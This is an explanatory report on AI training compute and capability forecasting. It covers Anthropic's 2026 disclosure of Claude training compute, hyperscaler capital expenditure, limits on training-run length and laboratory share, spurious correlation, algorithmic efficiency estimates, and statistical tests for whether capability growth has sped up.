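The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are counted. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year for the largest models of any kind since 2018, and about fivefold a year for the largest language models after mid-2020. For notable language models as a whole, it found growth of up to ninefold a year between 2017 and 2024, partly because language models were catching up with the largest systems in other fields.

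### Anthropic's figures for Claude

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Kaplan's article. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models "used considerably less". It also says the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

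Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Laboratories usually keep compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage.

One outside estimate shows how such errors arise. The LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Nesov had worked partly from the models' price and Anthropic's likely profit margin, and estimated 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. That makes 78 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested that 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter were more likely,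 which gives 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much.

The estimate of the model's size enters this calculation twice, once directly and once through the number of tokens. A guess that is 44 percent too high therefore doubles the estimated compute, and doubling the tokens per parameter doubles it again. Estimates based on hardware can be just as sensitive to assumptions. Nesov had assumed 50,000 H100s running in 8-bit arithmetic and now thinks 25,000 running in 16-bit is more likely. An H100 is about half as fast in 16-bit, so this change also cuts the estimate by a factor of four.

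Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. The statement doesn't refute Epoch AI's growth rate of 5 times a year, because that rate describes the language models with the most training compute at release, and a model can be among the best in the world without being one of those. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, growth of 5 times a year would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026, at least 25 times the compute used for most of the year's Claude models.

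Training compute for Claude models has probably grown more slowly than that. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, growth of 5 times a year would have taken them past 10^26 FLOP around November 2025. Using the general trend to fill in missing figures for Claude would have given estimates that were too high for most of the 2026 models. This matters when testing whether capability follows compute, because overestimating compute makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

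The disclosure also matters for regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI law, it treated 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation. According to IT之家, it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, partly because the higher threshold can miss capable models.

Anthropic had enough chips for larger runs. A million H100-equivalents, running for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. A run of 10^26 would use about 3 percent of that, leaving the rest for experiments, other models and serving customers.

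A laboratory's R&D compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, may therefore be a better measure of its research effort than any single run. Figures for it are scarce, and Epoch AI could separate R&D compute from other compute for only three companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. If other laboratories regularly published the same breakdown, outsiders could tell whether a smaller training run meant less research or only a different use of the chips.

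### What the cloud companies spend

A few large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies' capital expenditure is therefore the usual measure of investment in AI.

Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Their total for the year could pass $700 billion, about 70 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. To reach $700 billion, they would have to average about $190 billion in each remaining quarter, so the annual figure depends on rapid growth during the year.

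Published totals often differ because they cover different things. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025 and, if the trend continues, $770 billion for 2026. These totals include Oracle as well as the other four companies. They also include new finance leases, under which a company takes on equipment or buildings and pays for them over time. Some companies include these leases in the capex they report on earnings calls and others don't, so Epoch AI takes both leases and cash spending from the companies' financial filings.

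Epoch AI finds that the five companies' cash capital expenditure grew about 70 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash from their operations grew only 23 percent a year, which makes it urgent to ask separately whether AI revenue can support the spending.

Capex is still an imperfect measure of AI spending. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all the cloud companies buy servers for ordinary computing. Some AI spending goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and maintenance of existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), so it adds no computing power straight away. The total for these companies also leaves out chips that other firms and governments buy.

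Adding the AI laboratories' spending to this total would count the same chips twice. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and that spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But Anthropic rents most of its chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose capex already includes the cost of those chips.

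### From dollars to computing power

Growth in spending and growth in chip sales are linked almost by arithmetic. Capex has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the performance that a dollar of chips buys has grown by 1.49. Together they imply that the computing power of new chips should grow by

1.7 × 1.49 = 2.53 times a year,

which matches Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 for chip sales.

Part of this match is true by definition, as it was for training costs. But the calculation does test whether spending on chips has grown at the same rate as total capex. Chip spending could have grown faster, for example if companies had shifted part of their budgets from buildings to chips. The match suggests that any such shifts have been small or have cancelled out.

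The agreement also depends on the choice of figures. The three growth rates cover slightly different periods, and the figure for performance per dollar adjusts for inflation while the capex figure does not. Adjusting capex for inflation of 3 percent a year would lower the product from 2.53 to 2.46. A lower estimate of hardware progress has a larger effect. Epoch AI's analysis of training times uses growth of 1.35 times a year, which would give a product of 2.3.

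The relation also may not hold in a given year. Performance per dollar was flat for a time before buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so 70 percent more spending would then have bought only about 70 percent more computing power.

The relation between capex and compute is still useful for forecasting over several years. If capex growth slowed to 30 percent a year while chips kept improving at the recent rate, the computing power of chips sold would grow by about 90 percent a year. If capex stopped growing, that computing power would still grow by about 50 percent a year.

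The same conversion doesn't work for laboratories that rent chips, because they pay market prices, which can rise even while the chips improve. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026 as supply tightened. If a laboratory's spending quadruples while the price per H100-equivalent rises 30 percent, its capacity will grow by a factor of 3.1. A forecaster who assumed that chip improvements would lower the rent would expect it to grow by a factor of 6.

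### Why the largest runs grew faster than chip sales

If training compute for the largest runs grows by a factor of 5 a year and the computing power of new chips by only 2.5, other sources must account for the remaining factor of two. One is longer training runs, because a chip performs twice as many operations in six months as in three. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 1.3 to 1.5).

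Longer runs and more chips together multiply compute by 2.5 × 1.4, or 3.5, each year. To reach a factor of 5, the largest runs' share of the world's chips must also have grown by about 43 percent a year, unless developers got more operations out of each chip. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, for example, can double an H100's peak speed, but only once.

Growth in the size of data centres supports this explanation. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows 3.3 times a year. Multiplying by 1.4 to account for longer training runs gives 4.6 times a year, close to the estimated growth in training compute. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

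### The limit on run length

Training times can't keep growing, because a long run ties a developer to old technology. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model on a fixed date and starts training T years before it. A larger T gives the chips more time to work, but the laboratory must start with older chips and algorithms. In Epoch AI's analysis, algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, or 4.05 times together. The effective compute of the finished run is then proportional to

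T ÷ 4.05^T.

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months. An 18-month run would reach about 70 percent as much effective compute by the same release date, although it would use its chips for more than twice as long.

On current trends the largest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, but the 90 percent interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029. A large part of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a run falls to 5.7 months.

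Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster. They could do so by building larger clusters or spreading a run across several sites.

### The limit on laboratories' share

The largest laboratories could still take a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Together with xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory, they probably used less than half. Other AI developers, recommendation systems for feeds and advertising, and models for images or biology used much of the rest.

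OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry. Some forecasters expect each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power. To show where this leads, Epoch AI imagines two laboratories that start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, so their share rises by a third each year. The table works through this example, starting with a world stock of 100 units.

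| Year | Two laboratories | World | Laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% |
| 6 | 81,920 | 72,900 | 112% |

The laboratories' share of the world's chips doubles in about two and a half years, and in the sixth year they would need more chips than exist. Before then, either their growth would have to slow or the world's stock would have to grow faster. If the world's stock grew 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for chip sales, the laboratories would reach that limit in about three and a half years.

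The example is deliberately simple. Epoch AI cautions that there is too little data for firm trend lines, and other customers would probably bid up the price of chips long before two companies held most of them. Even from a starting share of only 10 percent, the laboratories would reach 100 percent in eight years if their compute grew fourfold each year and the total grew threefold.

After that, the laboratories could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry did the same. With chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, capex would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year. If capex were $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers possible, it would reach $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

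AI development would continue even if compute grew more slowly. Companies would keep adding chips even with flat capex, each new chip generation would be faster, and researchers could keep improving models with the compute they already had.

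## Testing whether capability follows compute

Compute and AI capability have both risen steeply for more than a decade, so a chart of one against the other shows a close fit. We would see that fit whether compute drove capability or capability came mostly from better algorithms that researchers happened to develop in the same years. Slower compute growth would affect capability very differently in the two cases, so forecasters need evidence that can separate them.

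### Why rising series correlate

The table shows two invented series, the number of cafés in one town and the membership of a chess club in another.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| Chess players | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 33 | 36 |

The number of cafés in the town and the number of chess players in the club have a correlation of 0.99. A straight line fitted to them has an R² of 0.97, so the number of cafés accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the number of chess players. But the correlation between their yearly changes is exactly zero. The town gains 1 and 3 cafés in alternate years, while the club gains 1, 1, 3 and 3 members and then repeats the pattern.

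Series without a steady trend can mislead in the same way. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test should have found a relationship in about 5 percent of pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship 96 percent of the time, with an average R² of 0.59. *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* (2015) notes that collecting more data makes the problem worse.

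It is easy to make the same mistake with AI data. A LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, matches METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all the models, ten times more compute goes with a time horizon about five times longer, with an R² of 0.73. But time horizon correlates even better with release date. The post also points out that Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon, so the factor of five includes some unknown amount of algorithmic progress.

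### Changes, gaps and small samples

The simplest remedy is differencing, or comparing the changes in two series instead of their levels. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing cut the false findings for pairs of random walks to 8 percent. Granger and Newbold also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other spending between 1947 and 1962, whose R² fell from 0.99 in levels to −0.03 in changes (R² can fall slightly below zero when corrected for the number of variables).

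For AI, differencing would test whether capability grew unusually fast in periods when compute did. If both grow at constant rates, there are no such periods, so their changes vary only because of noise and the test can't show whether the two are related.

Cointegration analysis keeps the information in the levels of the series. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. Suppose the logarithm of time horizon usually equals 0.9 times the logarithm of compute plus a constant. If models get ahead of that relation for a year and then fall back towards it, the series are cointegrated. In a spurious regression, the gap from the fitted relation drifts and doesn't reliably close. An error-correction model predicts the next change in time horizon from the change in compute and the size of the current gap. *Spurious Regressions* (Granger, 2018)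 describes such models as a solution in some cases.

Compute could still matter even if a test fails to find cointegration between capability and compute. Algorithms also improve over time, and if their progress drifts independently of compute, the gap between capability and compute will drift too, even if every extra chip makes models better.

A few dozen model releases also give these tests little power. With 30 releases, and so 29 changes, a standard test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 between changes in compute and changes in capability about 80 percent of the time, but a correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time. Differencing removes the trend but none of the measurement error, which lowers these detection rates further. Successive record-setting reasoning models are on average about 2 ECI points apart, while the uncertainty interval for a single model can be more than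 6 points wide.

### Splitting effective compute

A better approach is to estimate separately what compute and algorithms contribute. Their contributions multiply to give effective compute, so their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 6 times, effective compute grows 30 times a year:

0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 orders of magnitude.

On these figures, compute accounts for 47 percent of the growth and efficiency for 53 percent.

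The factor of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. They write a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from more compute with an unchanged training recipe and b is the quality of the recipe. They first estimate k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, give an average k of 0.168. They then calculate b for models at the capability frontier and find that it rises by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need

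e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much compute each year.

The result depends heavily on k. If compute adds little to capability within a family, better recipes must explain more of the progress over time. The table shows the same calculation for each Llama generation, with training compute growing fivefold each year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth per year | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
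|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 50% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 35% |

When Ho and colleagues include statistical uncertainty, they estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 1 to 50 a year. A factor of 1 means no growth, so algorithms could contribute anywhere from nothing to more than twice as much as compute.

Other estimates mostly lie between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. An earlier study led by Anson Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated about 3-fold for pretraining. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10-fold when later training stages are included, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

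Most of these studies rely on similar observational data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms can compete with less data, a sample of released models will understate how much extra data helps, and the analysis will attribute too much progress to the passage of time.

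Whitfill finds a sign of this in the 2024 study. Its estimate of how strongly loss responds to more data was 0.04, while experiments with fixed algorithms give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that the study overstated the logarithmic rate of progress about ninefold, making a true rate of 13 percent a year look like a tripling each year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the studies differ in other ways. The bias can also understate progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year appears as 93 percent if laboratories with better algorithms use less data, and as 16.5 percent if they use more.

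Taking k from model families with a fixed recipe, as Ho and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem. But even a correct estimate of efficiency growth doesn't identify the source of that growth. Epoch AI suspects that much of it comes from better training data. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Spending on data and chips has risen together, so a regression that leaves out data may overstate the effect of compute.

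### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Improving efficiency takes compute, because researchers test new algorithms by training models. The decomposition leaves this out and treats efficiency as if it improved by itself. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model around this dependence and conclude that time-horizon growth is proportional to growth in R&D compute.

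They begin by assuming that time horizon (Y) depends only on effective compute, which is efficiency (A) times training compute (C). Writing g for a logarithmic growth rate, this gives

g_Y = γ × (g_A + g_C),

where γ is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same.

They then assume that experimental compute (E) produces improvements in efficiency:

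dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ × g_E = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

With compute growing as fast as it has, efficiency growth gets close to this steady rate within months.

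Finally, they assume that laboratories split their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate as the total (g_R), and substituting gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, that is possible only if γ was also constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute will halve the growth rate of time horizon.

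Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiplier is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89. If R&D compute grows fivefold a year, time horizon should grow about 4.2-fold a year.

#### The test on Llama and Qwen

The historical trends can't test this model, because Whitfill and colleagues used them to derive it. But the model also predicts that, within a family of AI models with the same algorithms, the logarithm of time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in every family.

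They checked this prediction on two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points and gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels.

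But the largest models fell below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the larger ones had more parameters but no more data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens at higher compute fits even better, with an R² of 0.972, so returns to compute may be diminishing.

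A γ of 0.454 means that ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer if the algorithms stay the same. The LessWrong comparison across all models gave a factor of five. The difference is roughly what one would expect if the models with more compute also had better algorithms.

However, the test covers only the step from training compute to time horizon. It provides no evidence that experimental compute drives efficiency, and the forecast of a proportional slowdown depends on that claim.

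#### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of slower compute growth using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. In this scenario, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the old trend implies.

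Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would reach in 2029 takes two years instead of one, so it arrives one year late. A milestone that the old trend would reach in 2032 arrives four years late.

Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues use the flattening curve, a one-week time horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. These dates illustrate how the model works and aren't firm predictions, since OpenAI's spending plans can change. The assumed slowdown starts around 2028, so compute data from 2026 can't yet confirm or refute the forecast.

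### If compute growth halves

Halving a growth rate here means halving its logarithm, so half of 5 times a year is 2.24 times (the square root of 5), not 2.5 times. If time horizons start out doubling every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, the Whitfill model predicts that they will slow to doubling every 14 months. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would then take almost four years instead of almost two.

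The prediction changes if efficiency doesn't depend on compute. Suppose researchers kept improving efficiency sixfold a year even as compute growth slowed. Effective compute would then grow by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year (0.35 from compute and 0.78 from efficiency) instead of 1.48, which is only 24 percent slower. Whitfill and colleagues also calculate an intermediate case in which efficiency depends on both experiments and human researchers, and the number of researchers keeps growing at its previous rate.

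| What drives efficiency | Fall in time-horizon growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither experimental compute nor training compute | 24% | 9.2 months |
| Experimental compute and researchers | 45% | 12.7 months |
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 14 months |

The gap between the first and last rows matters more for forecasts than the exact value of γ, which cancels out of these percentages. The fall in the first row also depends on how fast efficiency improves. It would be 30 percent if efficiency tripled each year and 21 percent if it grew tenfold each year.

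### Which assumptions could fail

Leaving out researchers causes only a limited error. The 45 percent figure assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of 2 to 3 times a year for frontier laboratories. If staff grows 2.5 times a year, and compute grew 5 times a year before the slowdown, the Whitfill formula gives a fall of about 39 percent. If investors cut funding for chips, laboratories would probably hire more slowly too, which would bring the figure back towards 50 percent.

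AI systems that do research could cause a larger error. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits progress. This assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next without additional chips. If such an acceleration began, capability could keep accelerating after compute growth had slowed.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

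- the growth in efficiency that comes with each 1 percent of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 percent;
- the proportional rise in research effort from each additional ECI point;
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5.

Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9 percent a point over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the return to each point is rising.

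The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. The value of 6.5 comes from a regression across different models, so it may include some of the effect of better algorithms as well as that of compute. Ho and colleagues' estimate from within the Llama families converts to roughly 4 ECI points. They also find that efficiency grows sixfold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold. Using both of Ho and colleagues' numbers leaves the threshold at about 15 percent. Using only their efficiency figure would lower it to about 9 percent, the same as the estimate of the current effect, so analysts shouldn't mix inputs from different studies.

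Cunningham and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept making progress for longer. This result supports the Whitfill assumption for the agents of mid-2026, although later systems may do better. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which would count against the assumption if growth in compute can't explain it.

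The evidence on γ is also narrow. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are both open-weight families from 2024, and neither had the long reasoning training used for recent frontier models. Llama 3.1 has the lowest k of the three Llama generations that Ho and colleagues studied, so a test on Llama 2 might have given a different slope. The growth of time horizons may not be steady either, since Epoch AI finds that it sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

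### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The analysis so far treats efficiency as a single multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by retraining small language models without particular innovations, a method called ablation. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM. The 2024 study had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

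Most of the missing progress may come from innovations that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind most current language models, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that the switch to early Transformers produced a 352-fold efficiency gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies this gain by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain by 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

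Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 5 times a year, the measured advantage grows by 62 percent a year, even if nobody invents anything else. An analyst would record this as steady algorithmic progress, but the progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. Some of the 0.78 orders of magnitude a year that the decomposition attributes to algorithms may therefore depend on compute.

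The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of a model works on each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. An efficiency growth rate is hard to interpret unless the analyst names the older algorithm and the amount of compute.

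The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments were small. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so applying the results to frontier models means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two changes still explain most of the gain the researchers can account for if the difference in slope is 25 percent larger or smaller. But better tuning of the LSTMs might have changed the slope. The 2024 study also looked for changes in how performance scales and found them negligible, but it used observational data, which has the selection problem Whitfill describes. Controlled experiments, even small ones, are better evidence on this point.

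If efficiency gains do depend on scale, a compute slowdown would hurt efficiency. The Whitfill model predicts this too, but for a different reason. In that model, researchers make fewer discoveries because they can run fewer experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, developers benefit less from existing discoveries because their final training runs are smaller. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore do more damage in Gundlach and colleagues' account, while a cut in experiments would do more in the Whitfill model. Both effects could operate at once. Josephson, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, finds that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

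However, researchers might adapt to a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, laboratories would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Past data would then exaggerate the long-run harm from a slowdown, because laboratories had little reason to look for such algorithms during that period.

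### Evidence that isolates the effect of compute

Comparisons within model families are the clearest evidence that compute causes capability. The developer changes the model's size and keeps the recipe the same, so better algorithms can't explain the difference. The Llama and Qwen results show a strong effect over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A more useful test for current models would include families that differ in the amount of reinforcement learning, but developers rarely publish such results.

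Ablations hold compute fixed and change the algorithm. Repeating them at several scales shows whether an innovation's benefit grows with compute. Ablations can't show how quickly researchers will find the next innovation, or how much compute the search will take.

A compute shock could test the whole chain from R&D compute to capability. Suppose a construction delay at a data centre cuts one laboratory's growth in R&D compute from 5 times to 2 times for a year, while a similar laboratory's compute still grows 5 times. If the Whitfill model is right, the second laboratory's time horizon should grow about 2.3 times as fast as the first's on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead grows 6 times a year regardless of compute, the ratio should be only about 1.4. The cause of the delay must be unrelated to the laboratory's algorithms, because a company that buys fewer chips when its new methods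 work well would make compute look unimportant.

Randomised experiments would avoid that problem. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be less reliable than an experiment, but directly relevant to how much efficiency depends on compute. Until laboratories publish such evidence, a forecaster who expects compute growth to halve should allow for time-horizon growth to fall by anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent.

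## Checking a speed-up in capability against compute

If compute drives capability, a lasting speed-up in capability should come with faster growth in compute. If compute kept growing at its old rate, something else must have changed, such as the algorithms or the way researchers work. But forecasters first have to establish that capability has sped up, because two or three strong releases in a row can look like a new trend.

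### How to test for a change of speed

The analyst first chooses which models to count. One common rule keeps only models that set a record on release, while another keeps every main numbered release. In 2026 these rules led to different conclusions about Anthropic's progress. The company had fitted a line to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year on its own version of the ECI. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1 point above it. Counting only record-setters leaves out Opus 4.7 and makes the trend appear to bend upwards, when the full set of releases shows one high score followed by a return close to the old line.

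The analyst then fits several curves to the same data, including at least one with no speed-up. A close fit is weak evidence for a curve, because a more flexible curve can nearly always get closer to past scores. Suppose an index rises 3 points with each half-yearly release, from 100 to 112, and then the sixth release scores 118. The best straight line misses each score slightly, while a line that bends after the fifth release passes through all six, but only the last score supports the bend.

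Later data can help show whether the sixth release was a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace. For the seventh release, the bent line predicts 124 and the straight line 120. A score of 121 would probably mean the jump was a one-off, while 124 would mean the faster pace had held for a second release. METR's original report on time horizons, for example, suggested that doubling times might have fallen from seven months to between three and five in 2024, but only six models supported this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that later models confirmed the speed-up, with time horizons doubling roughly every 3.5 months.

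Finally, the analyst tests whether the result is stable by dropping one model at a time and repeating the comparison. If leaving out a single model changes which curve fits better, there is too little data to support a claim about speed.

Another check is to vary the measurements themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic timing error could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and therefore how fast time horizons have grown.

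### Epoch AI's test on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies this procedure to four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two much as it built the ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from results on WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One version used record-setting models and another used named releases. The other two were daily series, one carrying the best score forward until a model beat it and one drawing a straight line between successive records. The straight lines stop a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI then fitted the eight curves in the table, where y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

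| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two straight segments | The pace changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
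| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

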